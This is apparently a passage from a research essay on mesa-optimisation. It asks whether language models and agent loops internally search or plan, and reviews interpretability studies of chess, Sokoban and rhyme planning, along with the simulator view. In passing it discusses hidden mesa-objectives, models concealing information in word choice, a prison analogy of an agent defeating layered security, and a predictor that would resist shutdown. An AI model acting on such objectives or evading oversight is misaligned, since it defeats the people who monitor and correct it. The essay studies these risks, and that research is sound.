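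The case is harder when nobody wrote the loop. Hubinger and colleagues would class the improvers in the *Self-Taught Optimizer* experiments as *meta-optimisation*, because the task itself was to optimise. They use "mesa" for search that arises because it helps with some other task. But a developer could use an automated search to find a loop for fixing software bugs. If the loop it found ranked candidate fixes by a standard that nobody had written, the whole loop would meet all three conditions. In discussing Drexler's AI services, Hubinger and colleagues allow a similar case, in which a chain of services that build other services counts as the base optimiser of the last one. The deployed system therefore fails the condition only because of how people currently make loops.

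### Search written out in text

Rollouts are harder to judge. Suppose that after the permission error, the model writes a note in a working space that engineers call a *scratchpad* before issuing its next command. It writes that emptying the cache would free 14 GB and lose nothing, that deleting the Documents folder would free 6 GB and lose somebody's work, and that the cache is therefore the better choice. The note contains options, a standard and a decision. If writing it is a search, it is still unclear whether the search is internal.

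One can argue that the note isn't part of the mesa-optimiser, because Hubinger and colleagues identify a mesa-optimiser with a neural network and the note is outside the network. The loop's software stores the note, and anyone can read or change it before the next pass.

But if the candidate is the whole rollout, the note is part of it. Hubinger and colleagues think that being able to save and recall information favours mesa-optimisation, because it gives an algorithm more time to finish a computation. Their simplest example is a recurrent network, which passes numbers from one step to the next, much as a language model in a rollout passes words. It would be odd to call a search external only because its intermediate results are in English rather than unreadable numbers.

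Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, allows that a mesa-optimiser could form within a single forward pass or across several, with earlier passes leaving information for later ones. The model could even hide this information in its choice of words, although Millidge thinks it probably would not learn to do so easily from ordinary text prediction. The purpose of a scratchpad is to pass information from earlier passes to later ones.

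A more serious doubt is whether the note guides the system's behaviour. Filan imagines a maze program with a variable called `my_utility`, which stands for the longest path, and a function called `my_maximizer`, which an incompetent programmer has set to a routine that minimises. Anyone who read only the names would expect the program to find the longest path, but it finds the shortest. Hubinger agreed on AXRP that the program's real objective is the reverse of the labelled one, and concluded that one has to look at how a program uses its parts.

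The sentences in a scratchpad may be no more reliable than those names. One could test this by changing "14 GB" to "14 MB" in the note and running the model again from that point. If the model chooses a different command, the written comparison helped determine its choice, but if it still empties the cache, something else determined it.

The original hubcap run contained no such note. The model tried one command, got an error and tried another, which also looks like search. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes selection processes from control processes. A selection process can try many options and compare them before it settles on one. A control process, such as a thermostat, acts directly on the world as it goes, and it may have no explicit objective, in which case an observer has to infer one. Demski points out that the definition of a mesa-optimiser covers selection but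 not control. Hubcap is a control process because every command changes the real disk, while best-of-n on disposable copies of the disk is selection. A bare hubcap rollout therefore fails the search condition, unless there is a search inside the individual passes.

### A goal that arrives in the prompt

If the written comparison is genuine, the rollout scores its options by a standard the user typed in, and it isn't obvious that this standard counts as the model's own objective.

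An optimiser's objective only has to be explicitly represented in the system, so a line in the context would be enough. But a mesa-objective has to come from training, and "free ten gigabytes" came from the prompt. A rollout can therefore be an optimiser even though the prompted goal is not a mesa-objective.

Forum commenters disagreed about whether GPT-4 is an optimiser in the 2019 sense. Some argued that it isn't, because such an optimiser has a fixed objective, whereas GPT-4 will work towards almost anything a prompt asks for and usually optimises nothing if the prompt doesn't ask. Others answered that gradient descent is equally flexible, since it minimises whatever function a programmer supplies, and yet it is the standard example of an optimiser. The reply was that gradient descent in general can be written GD(f, o), where f is a network and o is an objective, but every actual training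 run fixes one particular o, and the optimiser in the theory is that fixed version, GDₒ(f).

This seems right about gradient descent, but a similar argument applies to rollouts. Let M(h, g) denote a model that continues the history h under the goal g. The hubcap script writes g into the context once and leaves it there, so we can treat the model as M_g(h), with one fixed objective, for the whole run. If GDₒ can be an optimiser, so can M_g, although its objective did not come from training.

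Hubinger and colleagues describe an intermediate possibility, in which information about an objective enters a trained model through its input and the mesa-objective can "point to" that information without containing it. They were writing about the objective used in training, but the idea also applies to a user's request. A model might have learned an objective like "achieve whatever goal is written on the line marked GOAL". That would be a true mesa-objective, present before the user typed anything, and the request about the disk would only fill in the details. Whether any model has such an objective again depends on its weights.

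It helps to ask separately where the search came from and where the objective came from:

| | Objective from training | Objective written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Search from training** | Mesa-optimiser in the strict sense | Rollout that compares options under a prompted goal |
| **Search written by a person** | Hand-written search with a learned scorer | Best-of-n with a hand-written scorer; Google Maps |

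Hubinger and colleagues discuss hand-written search with a learned scorer as a possible safety measure, because designers could then train the objective directly. A prompted rollout that actually compares options has the reverse arrangement, with learned search and a hand-written objective, so the term "mesa-optimiser" only partly fits it.

A prompted goal also doesn't rule out a mesa-objective. *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* argues that looped language models may make parts of alignment easier because they take their goals as input in English, but grants that training could still create mesa-optimisers inside the models. A system could then have both kinds of objective, and the disk run would look the same with or without the mesa-objective as long as both led to the same commands.

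### Containing an optimiser and being one

An early reader of the definition raised another objection. The reader imagined a network with general search machinery that it sometimes uses to predict what people will do and sometimes to make plans, and argued that such a network contains an optimiser but is not one itself. In the disk example, the model might search to predict which command an administrator would choose, and the objective of that search would then be the administrator's.

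The reply to the reader was that training produced all of this, including whatever decides when to search and what to search for, so the machinery isn't a separate thing inside the network. Hubinger said something similar on AXRP when Filan asked whether a person who decides to play Go and then plans moves is a mesa-mesa-optimiser. Hubinger guessed not, because the person is probably using the same machinery for deciding and planning, and is one optimiser that optimises for different things at different times.

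That answer works better for people than for predictors. Someone who takes up Go has wants that gave them a reason to play and that remain after the game ends. A predictor may have nothing comparable. If it searches only to predict text, and takes on a different objective each time, then "contains an optimiser" seems the better description, because "is an optimiser" suggests a constant aim that the network lacks.

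Other commenters argue that every large language model since GPT-3 has been a mesa-optimiser in a much weaker sense, because these models can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which already involves some search, optimisation or learning. On this view, a model that follows strange and detailed instructions optimises more than one that produces random sports news.

Mesa-optimisation may well come in degrees. But a network can compute the answer that a search would have found without being able to search for anything else. If producing such answers is enough, then every program optimises something, because there is always some function that is highest when the program does what it does. The definition would then cover even a bottle cap, which it is meant to exclude.

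### Definitions that do without search

Barnett (2019), in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, argued that the strict definition leaves out too much. Humans are supposed to be the standard example, but most of what they do involves no explicit search. In Barnett's view, the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives when it makes a decision, after heuristics have done most of the selection.

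Barnett also described a small network that learns to move around a maze containing chests and keys, where going to the nearest key is a good way to earn reward. The network can do this without searching over possible plans, by following the wall until a key comes into view and then moving towards it. The only selection happens at the output, where the network takes the highest-scoring move. In an environment where keys are useless, it may still collect them competently, which is the kind of failure the theory of mesa-optimisers is meant to explain.

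Barnett preferred the term *malign generalisation*, which applies when a system trained for one objective does something so bad after deployment that complete failure would have been better. Whether the term applies depends on how the system behaves in new conditions, not on which part of the disk script searches, or whether any part does.

One of the 2019 paper's co-authors replied in the comments under Barnett's post. They were willing to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimisers, but wanted to keep the claim that a system's own goals generally differ from the criterion by which training selected it. The second claim makes sense under almost any account of what goals are.

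A different commenter used a story about a prison to argue that explicit search matters even when it is rare. Alice thinks only about escaping. Carol reads, works and talks to people, and would leave only if she happened to find an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on his escape. The prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. Carol gets out only if all five happen to fail at once, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Bob will sooner or later arrange for them to fail together. Psychologically he resembles Carol, but from the prison architect's point of view he is much more like Alice. A model that searches in one pass out of a hundred could be like Bob, provided that its searches serve an objective of its own.

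In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski (2021) proposed a broader definition that includes *mesa-controllers*, trained systems that steer effectively towards an objective by any method, such as reacting like a thermostat or repeating memorised moves. Demski's main argument is that two equally effective systems are equally worrying, even if only one of them searches.

Demski also argues that "search" has no clear boundary. Suppose a program has to find the x that makes (x − 3)² smallest. It could try a thousand values and keep the best, which is plainly a search. It could start with a guess and improve it step by step. Or it could solve 2(x − 3) = 0 and get 3 without comparing any values. Demski's own list runs from brute force through methods like these to decision trees and finally to lookup tables.

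Attempts to define search and optimisation precisely have not gone well. *Searching for Searching for Search* compared several search algorithms to find a tight definition, but the result was too broad to be useful. *Defining optimization*, a research group's description of its work, lists defining optimisation among the group's core problems and says that people tend to feel they know it when they see it.

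Richard Ngo objected that the broader definition takes in every highly competent policy, so one might as well say "competent policy". Demski responded by excluding systems that are totally *myopic*, roughly those concerned only with their immediate output, but was unsure how to define this. Without that requirement, the model in the disk script is a mesa-controller, because in the loop it steers quite effectively towards prompted goals. But pretraining scored each prediction only against the next token, so a pretrained model may well be myopic in Demski's sense, and the steering would then be a property of the loop.

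Demski also considers keeping the objective condition and dropping search. A system that doesn't represent a goal separately from its knowledge has little reason to go wrong consistently in one direction. The disk script as a whole easily meets this condition, since its goal is on its own line and its knowledge of disks is in the weights. It is again unknown whether the weights alone meet it.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

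Millidge divides the subject differently. *Direct optimisation* works out the best response to a situation when the situation arises, as the expected-utility rule for choosing commands does. A chess program does this when it explores a tree of possible moves. *Amortised optimisation* uses a collection of past situations sᵢ with successful solutions aᵢ, and learns a function f that maps one to the other. In simplified form, training looks for the settings φ that make the total error ℓ smallest:

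φ* = argmin_φ Σᵢ ℓ(f_φ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

After that, the system responds to a new situation s by computing f_φ*(s), which takes little computation. The name "amortised" comes from spreading the large amount of computation needed for learning over many uses.

A pretrained language model is an amortised optimiser whose solutions come from what people wrote. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the best action, but the language model would perfectly reproduce the range of solutions in its data, including the poor ones. In the earlier example, 60% of people respond to a permission error by retrying with administrator's rights. Further training would only bring the model closer to retrying 60% of the time, although retrying hardly ever works in that situation.

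In Millidge's terms, a model is a mesa-optimiser if amortised training has built a direct optimiser into f. This could happen because solving a problem is sometimes the best way to predict its solution. In 2022, Millidge thought the design of networks at the time made a powerful direct optimiser unlikely within a single pass, which has a fixed length and no support for branching. One commenter thought this too confident, arguing that nobody really knows what direct optimisation requires of a network and that models that imitate human planners so well are probably doing something close to it.

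Running the model repeatedly removes the fixed limit on length. Millidge considers step-by-step reasoning in text a very basic form of direct optimisation, so a rollout with a working scratchpad would qualify to some extent. Best-of-n makes the deployed system a hybrid, much like DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. In AlphaGo, a learned policy suggests promising moves and a hand-written planner compares them. People are also hybrids, since they act from habit in familiar situations and can plan in new ones.

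As some readers remarked, "direct optimiser" means nearly the same as "optimiser" in the strict sense. "Amortised" is the useful addition, because it describes what a model that doesn't search is doing. The strict definition only classifies such a model as a non-optimiser, which makes it hard to see how it could be so good at reaching goals.

### Judging a system by where it ends up

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimising system* as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, and continues to do so when disturbed. The system includes both the thing that acts and the thing it acts on, and Flint does not look for a part that does the optimising. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess with 5 while the program is running, it will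 still arrive at 1.414. Another is a team of people building a house, who will put the walls back up if somebody removes them at night.

The disk script qualifies as an optimising system if one counts the computer, the disk and the model as a single system. The target states are those with ten gigabytes free and all the photographs present. If someone copied a large film onto the disk or locked the cache folder while the loop was running, the model's later commands would probably compensate. Nothing would correct such a change after the model had output DONE, so the script is an optimising system for only a few minutes.

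Flint also asks how easily one can give a system a different target. Changing a few words of the prompt gives the disk script a different target. No similarly small change would make a ball roll to a different part of a valley, and one would have to alter the genes in all of a tree's cells at once to make it grow leaves of another shape.

Flint's definition reverses the strict verdicts. The deployed system qualifies, but the stored weights don't, because they never move towards a target state. A single forward pass probably doesn't qualify either, because Flint classes a network that identifies faces in one pass as an AI system but not an optimising system. The definition is very broad, since it also includes the ball in the valley.

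An evaluator could check Flint's verdict in an afternoon by changing what is on the disk and watching what happens, but the result would not show whether the model searches.

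## Evidence that language models search or plan internally

To find out whether language models search internally, some researchers have reasoned from the training objective to what gradient descent should produce. Others have examined trained networks for a procedure that compares options by an internally represented objective, which the strict definition of a mesa-optimiser requires.

### Why prediction might reward looking ahead

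Pretraining scores a model only on the next token, but predicting it well sometimes requires thinking about later words, because writers choose words with later ones in mind. A 2020 forum post about GPT-3 illustrated this with a poem about cheese. The first two lines rhyme, and the third begins "Cheddar is". The obvious next word is "orange", but almost nothing rhymes with it, so a poet who thinks ahead will choose a different colour.

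An example with invented numbers shows how much this helps a predictor. Suppose poets think of "orange" first 80% of the time and "gold" the other 20%. They find a rhyme for "orange" in 5% of attempts and for "gold" in 90%, and they start again whenever they fail. The ratio of "orange" to "gold" in finished poems is then 0.80 × 0.05 to 0.20 × 0.90, so 82% of the poems have "gold". A model that has learned only what colour cheddar is will give "gold" a probability of 20%. Its average loss on this word, the mean of −ln of the probability it gave to the true word, is 1.36 nats. A model that takes the rhyme into account can reduce the loss to 0.47 nats.

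A model could choose the next word of a poem by internally continuing the poem with each candidate word and seeing which continuations work out. Beam search does this in ordinary code, and according to the 2020 argument, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could learn to do something similar. The model might then reuse this ability on other tasks, such as a chess problem in the training text that requires a win in six moves, where training would reward it for planning the moves.

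However, the loss depends only on the probabilities, and a model that has memorised that "gold" is easier to rhyme than "orange" also gets 0.47. The post conceded that this might usually be easier to learn.

Some commenters objected that a perfect predictor would gain nothing from looking ahead. For a word w, a context c and all possible continuations f,

P(w | c) = Σ_f P(w, f | c)

so the correct probability of "gold" already takes into account every way the poem could continue. That is true, but real networks are imperfect and have to approximate this sum somehow. Internal search is one method among several, and the useful question is whether it is a cheap one.

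Another objection was that text quickly becomes unpredictable. People write to tell readers things they could not have guessed, so a model's prediction of the next paragraph will usually be wrong. A text predictor should therefore benefit mostly from looking a few words ahead, unlike a chess player, who can benefit from looking ten moves ahead because good moves stay good.

### What a search costs

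*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives a more general reason to expect search. A hard task may need a complicated policy, but a network can implement one with a short procedure that searches for good responses instead of storing them. If training favours simple solutions, it should favour search.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* replies that a short program can still need a lot of computation. The shortest program for sorting a list probably shuffles it at random until it is in order, which takes about 2.4 billion billion shuffles on average for twenty items. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is scarce, but a network has a fixed amount of computation for each forward pass. In the post's example, a pass has at most fifty sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Computation used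 on candidates that the search then rejects could have gone into a better direct answer, so gradient descent should usually produce a bundle of heuristics.

The post allows for exceptions, such as randomly generated mazes, where search may outperform heuristics because there are few regularities to exploit. The argument also doesn't rule out thermostat-like control or an internal representation of a goal. It does weaken the analogy with human evolution, because a genome can hold only limited information, which favours brains with short descriptions, and gradient descent doesn't put that pressure on networks.

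As Demski had noted, "search" has no clear boundary, and commenters on the post defined it differently. One counted all general problem solving as search. The post's author counted only procedures that evaluate many candidates, and thought that people, who may consider a few dozen, are "not very search-like".

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that pretraining also reduces the pressure to plan. If the text reads "an accountant" and the model expected "a", it is penalised for one bad prediction, but training then supplies the correct "an" and the model can easily predict "accountant". Only a model that learns from its own rollouts has to continue from the wrong "a" during training.

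### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

The first experiments to use the term "mesa-optimisation" for transformers tested for a specific kind of optimiser. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposed that training on next-token prediction teaches a transformer to perform gradient descent in its forward pass. While reading a sequence, the network would build a small temporary model of it and improve that model as more tokens arrived. The weights would stay fixed, and the model would exist only in the *activations*, the numbers a network computes while processing a particular input.

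The arithmetic is simplest when the context is a list of number pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the task is to predict y for a new x. Let the temporary model be ŷ = Φx, starting from Φ = 0, and let its loss be ½ Σ (yᵢ − Φxᵢ)². One gradient step of size η gives Φ = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction is

ŷ = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.2 and a new x of 3, this gives Φ = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2 and a prediction of 6, which fits the pattern. A transformer's *attention* layer can compute this sum directly. The layer compares each position with earlier ones and collects information from those that match. Here it would multiply each earlier answer by the similarity of its x to the new one and add up the results. A simplified, linear form of attention can do this calculation exactly, and more layers can carry out more steps.

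The same formula can also be read as a sum of earlier answers weighted by similarity, with no optimisation involved. A single gradient step from zero doesn't compare any candidates either. Five steps of gradient descent would still not be very search-like by the inner-search post's standard, because whatever sets up the starting point and the error signal accounts for nearly all of the result. Even on the most generous reading, the model searches over a handful of temporary parameters, scored by squared error on the sequence in the context, and the search ends when the input does.

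### Look-ahead in a chess network

Networks trained on games provide better evidence of search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. The full engine uses hand-written tree search, but the policy network alone suggests a move in one forward pass. It is a transformer with the squares of the board in place of tokens.

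*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* studies the chess network Leela Chess Zero. The researchers chose tactical puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to solve without considering later moves. They first used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a network into another to see how the output changes. Patching activations at the squares where future moves would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of the current move. They also found *attention heads*, individual units of an attention layer, that carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. They then trained a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts a fact from the activations. It predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela had found a single best line. Because the researchers selected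 positions that favour look-ahead, the results show that the network can look ahead but don't measure how often it does.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this to positions up to seven moves ahead and found evidence that the network considers several possible sequences of moves. That is closer to the strict definition, because a search needs more than one option. How far the network looked ahead depended heavily on the position.

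Finding an algorithm in a network doesn't show that the algorithm determines the network's output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analyses on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to test whether look-ahead had failed or had worked normally and then been overridden. It concluded that learned priors, roughly the network's tendencies to favour certain moves, can override look-ahead. An evaluator who had found only the look-ahead circuit would have mispredicted the network's move.

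### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied recurrent networks trained on this game. These networks pass activations from one time step to the next. They were trained by *model-free* reinforcement learning, which rewards success but gives the network no search algorithm and no model of the rules.

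*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a network trained to play the warehouse puzzle Sokoban represents its future actions, and their relevant effects, at internal positions that correspond to squares of the warehouse. These representations amount to an imperfect, implicit model of the game, which appears to be enough for planning by search. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found a plan representation that predicts actions about fifty steps in advance and causally influences them. The plan gets longer and better over the first few steps of a level. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start, which gives it more time to compute, and training encouraged this behaviour.

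Showing the network the first image of a level ten times before it moves, which gives it extra time, raises the share of levels it solves by 4.7%, according to earlier work described in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The paper itself identified the groups of activations that hold the plan, which it calls path channels. For each square, these record the network's tendency to move in a given direction, either soon or later.

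This network comes closest to a mesa-optimiser of all those discussed here. Gradient descent produced a procedure that improves a plan while it runs. The procedure's apparent aim, getting boxes onto targets, is the same on every level and present before the level starts. But the network was trained with rewards for the outcome of whole games, which text prediction does not use, and it has acted only in a small grid world.

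### Planning a rhyme

Most of the evidence on language models concerns single words. Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans *latently*, without writing the plan down, if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write a lead-up that suits the word (backward planning).

They require evidence of causation because future words can often be read from a model's activations even when the model isn't planning. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict the next ten numbers, although counting in twos takes no planning. Likewise, a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was called, so representing "Austin" doesn't affect that choice.

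The best-known positive result comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), in which Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and let it complete the couplet. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model wrote a line about hunger ending in "rabbit", and that it already represented "rabbit" at the line break before that line. When the experimenters suppressed this representation, the model often ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed as well. They could also inject "green", which doesn't rhyme, and the model would write a line leading towards that word. The evidence was a small number of examples from one model, and because that model is closed, others could not reproduce it.

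Maar and colleagues tried a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, most of them in both a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. They averaged a model's activations over many first lines with one rhyme sound and subtracted the average for another. They added the difference to the model's activations at a single point near the end of a new first line, a technique called *steering*. In one example, the first line ended in "brick", and Gemma 2 9B normally continued with "enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain", it continued with "enduring sun and rain".

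To test whether the lead-up prepares for the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model they tested chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the wording of the second line already made that rhyme more likely. The effect also appeared in pretrained versions, though it was generally stronger in instruction-tuned ones.

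### Where the evidence for planning is weaker

Hanna and Ameisen found weaker evidence of planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The larger models planned forward when writing rhyming couplets. Steering at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme to the intended one about 40% of the time, while the best model rhymed only about 60% of the time without steering. But the words that the steered models wrote before the new rhyme made it no easier to produce than the original words did, which suggests little backward planning.

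The two tests measure slightly different things. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while they compared lead-ups, which may have hidden a small contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed everything except the wording, so their test can detect slight preparation for the rhyme. The results are compatible if these models prepare for rhymes a little but don't build the line around them.

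Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the place where the plan is held. They trained probes on Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models to read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, the probes did this clearly better than probes placed one word later. They then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme:

| Model | Can a probe read the rhyme at the line break? | Does patching there change the rhyme? |
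|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | Yes, in up to 63% of samples |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | Almost never |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | Almost never |

In Qwen and Llama, the information that affected the rhyme stayed on the last word of the first line, and the models kept attending to that word. A model that attends to "fright" as it writes each word can produce "night" without having chosen it in advance. In Gemma 3 27B, the information moved to the line break about halfway through the network, and five attention heads accounted for roughly 90% of the effect. The estimate of 63% is rough because it comes from five pairs of prompts with twenty samples each. Using steering, Maar and colleagues also found that the line break mattered in Gemma 3 27B but had little effect in most other models.

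A model that can plan doesn't always do so. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B on small programming tasks and found that it planned on some and improvised on others, with no clear rule for which. Sometimes the model planned towards a wrong answer. It also improvised on a poem task where Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned, and still produced a valid poem. The pretrained version of Gemma could plan too, so instruction tuning refined the ability but didn't create it.

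### Planning "a" or "an"

The clearest evidence in text-trained models concerns a much smaller plan. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was needed, in over 80% of cases, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

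Before writing the article, the models already contained *features* (patterns of activation that stand for a concept) for the word "accountant". Switching these features off made "an" less likely. When a model wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, even in mid-sized models. Boosting random features didn't help. On a similar task, models with under 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so they lacked the step from the answer back to the verb.

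This meets both conditions for planning, but the experiment doesn't show a search. The feature for "accountant" could come straight from an association with financial records, without the model considering any other profession. The "rabbit" experiment is more suggestive, since the model switched to "habit" when "rabbit" was suppressed. But a model that gives probabilities to many words would be expected to have a second candidate anyway. Showing a search would require finding something that scores the candidates.

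The planned word also only helps the model write the text. Hanna and Ameisen found that different tasks use different circuits, and they think models learn to plan piecemeal, starting where planning reduces the loss most. A model that plans ahead to choose "an" therefore doesn't necessarily have a general planner it could apply to disks.

### How many steps fit into one forward pass

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many successive steps models can work through without writing anything down. Their task uses a star-shaped graph, with several equally long branches running out from a centre. The model receives a list of the connections and the name of the point at the end of one branch, and has to name the first point on that branch. All the branches look alike near the centre, so the model can't do better than chance without tracing the connections. Training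 scored only the final answer, and each model trained on branches of a single length.

| Model | Longest branch with above-chance results |
|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained only on graphs | 3 steps |
| Qwen3 32B and GPT-4o, further trained on graphs | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, given examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

Models that learned the method on shorter branches could apply it to branches of up to eight steps, but models trained on longer branches did no better than guessing. The models are therefore limited mostly by their ability to discover the method. Xu and colleagues mention earlier work in which small transformers managed at least fifteen steps after training on a mixture of easy and hard cases. They also found that models taught to write out the steps could easily handle twenty steps after only twenty training updates.

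The attention patterns of the small transformer suggest that it works backwards from the named point to the centre. On a star graph, this avoids searching, because every point on a branch has only one neighbour closer to the centre. The result is therefore evidence about how many dependent steps fit into a forward pass, not about how many options a model compares. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and stronger models have come out since. Star graphs are also unusually free of shortcuts, so the limit in shell work could be quite different.

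The contrast with written reasoning supports Millidge's point that running a model repeatedly removes the limit of a single pass. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) found a related effect when Llama and Qwen models generated series of random samples. The information in the activations about future tokens fell steeply with distance, but it increased as the model's own output filled the context. By the end, the activations explained nearly 80% of the variation in future tokens for Llama and close to 100% for Qwen. A long run can therefore look increasingly as if it is following a plan, partly because there is more text to be consistent with.

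### What the searches are for

The experiments differ in what is being searched, what scores it and what the score is about:

| Network | Trained on | What it may search | What scores the options | What the objective concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* | Toy sequences | Parameters of a temporary model | Squared error | A toy loss on the current input |
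| Leela, studied by Jenner and colleagues | Chess | Lines of play | Not identified | A chess game |
| Recurrent network studied by Taufeeque and colleagues | Sokoban | Routes for boxes | Something learned from reward | A puzzle grid |
| Models studied by Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen | Text | At most a few candidate words | Not identified | The next few words |
| Larger models studied by Xu and colleagues | Text, in some cases then graphs | One path, traced backwards | A match with the named point | A graph in the prompt |

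A network that has learned to search could apply the search to whatever task the context specifies, so having a search procedure is different from having a goal. Planning a few words ahead involves a goal of sorts, but the goal of writing "accountant" lasts for two words and is useful because it makes the prediction of "an" more accurate. A mesa-objective that worries safety researchers would have to persist across tasks and concern the state of the world, such as whether the model keeps its access to the machine. None of the experiments on text-trained models tested for such an objective, so they are evidence neither for nor against one.

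A myopic model may still represent future tokens, as long as it does so only to predict the next one, as a participant explained in the forum discussion *How is “The object is” → ” a” or ” an” a case where*. A non-myopic model would accept a worse prediction now in exchange for better ones later.

This difference is measurable in principle. Suppose that at some point in real logs, administrators reboot half the time and empty a cache half the time. The rest of the log is hard to predict after a reboot, with a loss of 3 nats, and easy to predict after the cache is emptied, with a loss of 0.5 nats. A myopic model gives each command a probability of 50% and has a loss of 0.69 nats on the command. A model that prefers predictable futures might give 90% to emptying the cache. That raises its loss on the command to 1.20 nats, but in its own rollouts the expected loss on the rest of the log falls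 from 1.75 to 0.75 nats. In pretraining, the real log determines what comes next, so the preference would add 0.51 nats to the loss on the command without reducing the loss on the rest. Gradient descent should therefore work against it. A model that consistently overestimated the probability of commands with predictable consequences would be evidence of an objective beyond predicting the next token.

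A model with such an objective could still assign accurate probabilities to ordinary logs if it pursued the objective only in situations that its training text never covered. A test on ordinary logs would then miss the objective.

For more direct evidence, researchers would need to find an internal representation of some outcome that is active across unrelated tasks, such as clearing a disk and translating a letter, when no prompt mentions that outcome. Changing the representation should change the model's choices in all of those tasks in a coordinated way, whereas changing the feature for "accountant" alters an article and a noun. If one route to the outcome is blocked, the model should switch to another. It should also sometimes choose the outcome over the prompted goal when the two conflict.

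Hanna and Ameisen suggest that when no single word reveals a hidden goal, researchers could start from a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, and trace back what caused it. They note that little past work has done this, and that open research tracing circuits in models with more than eight billion parameters is rare.

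## How a predictor imitating an agent differs from an agent

A language model that continues a log of an administrator clearing a disk may have no goal of its own, even though the administrator in the log has one. *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, applies this distinction to language models in general, describing the model as a *simulator* and attributing goals to the simulated characters in its text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes the narrower claim that language models can predict how agents' observations, internal states and actions are related, although the models themselves have not been trained to act.

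### A rule and the characters that follow it

janus compares a language model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam, but if the student fails, the gap in knowledge is the student's. A better-prepared student would pass under the same laws. Similarly, a model's weights determine how any text is likely to continue, while the knowledge and aims on display belong to the particular text. The same weights will continue a log in which an administrator frees disk space and one in which a vandal fills the disk with junk. Both people can appear in a single story, and either disappears when the scene changes.

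A program that learns one game by reinforcement learning is usually the same thing as the agent that plays it, but a language model is distinct from the agents it simulates. One consequence is janus's *prediction orthogonality thesis*, that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of competence up to the limit of the model's own ability. Better prediction therefore doesn't have to produce better agents. For example, a model that improves at predicting a clumsy administrator will reproduce the administrator's mistakes more accurately.

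If the model were an agent whose only goal was to predict well, janus points out, it should want its text to be easy to predict and steer towards easy text. It should also try to improve itself and avoid being switched off. Pretraining doesn't reward any of this, because it never scores the effects of a rollout. This argument is about what training rewards, and janus applies it only if the model has learned the objective it was trained on. The essay leaves open whether a mesa-optimiser could form during predictive training, so the simulator view can't show that none has.

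*Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, contains the best-known objection to taking comfort from all this. The pessimist dismisses a helpful character's words as roleplay, since another prompt would make the same model speak as a cat or a rock. The optimist answers that "a simulation of an agent is an agent", and that the model does useful work by generalising from the steps a person would take. The optimist seems right about the disk script, since a deletion command from a simulated administrator removes real files once the loop runs it. That makes the deployed system an agent without putting a goal in the weights.

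The dialogue also discusses comparing the model to an alien actress who speaks her lines well but has plans of her own. A commenter objected that this assumes a small agent inside the model whose goals differ from the characters' goals, and that there is no evidence of one.

### The persona selection model

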